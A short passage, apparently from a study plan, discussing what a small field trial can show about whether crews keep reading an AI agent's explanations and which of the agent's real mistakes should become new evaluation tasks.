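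A field trial of that size could miss a large change in how many errors crews catch. It can still show whether crews keep reading the explanations after the first month, how much time they spend on them, and which of the agent's real mistakes the earlier tasks left out. Those mistakes can then become new tasks for the online stage.
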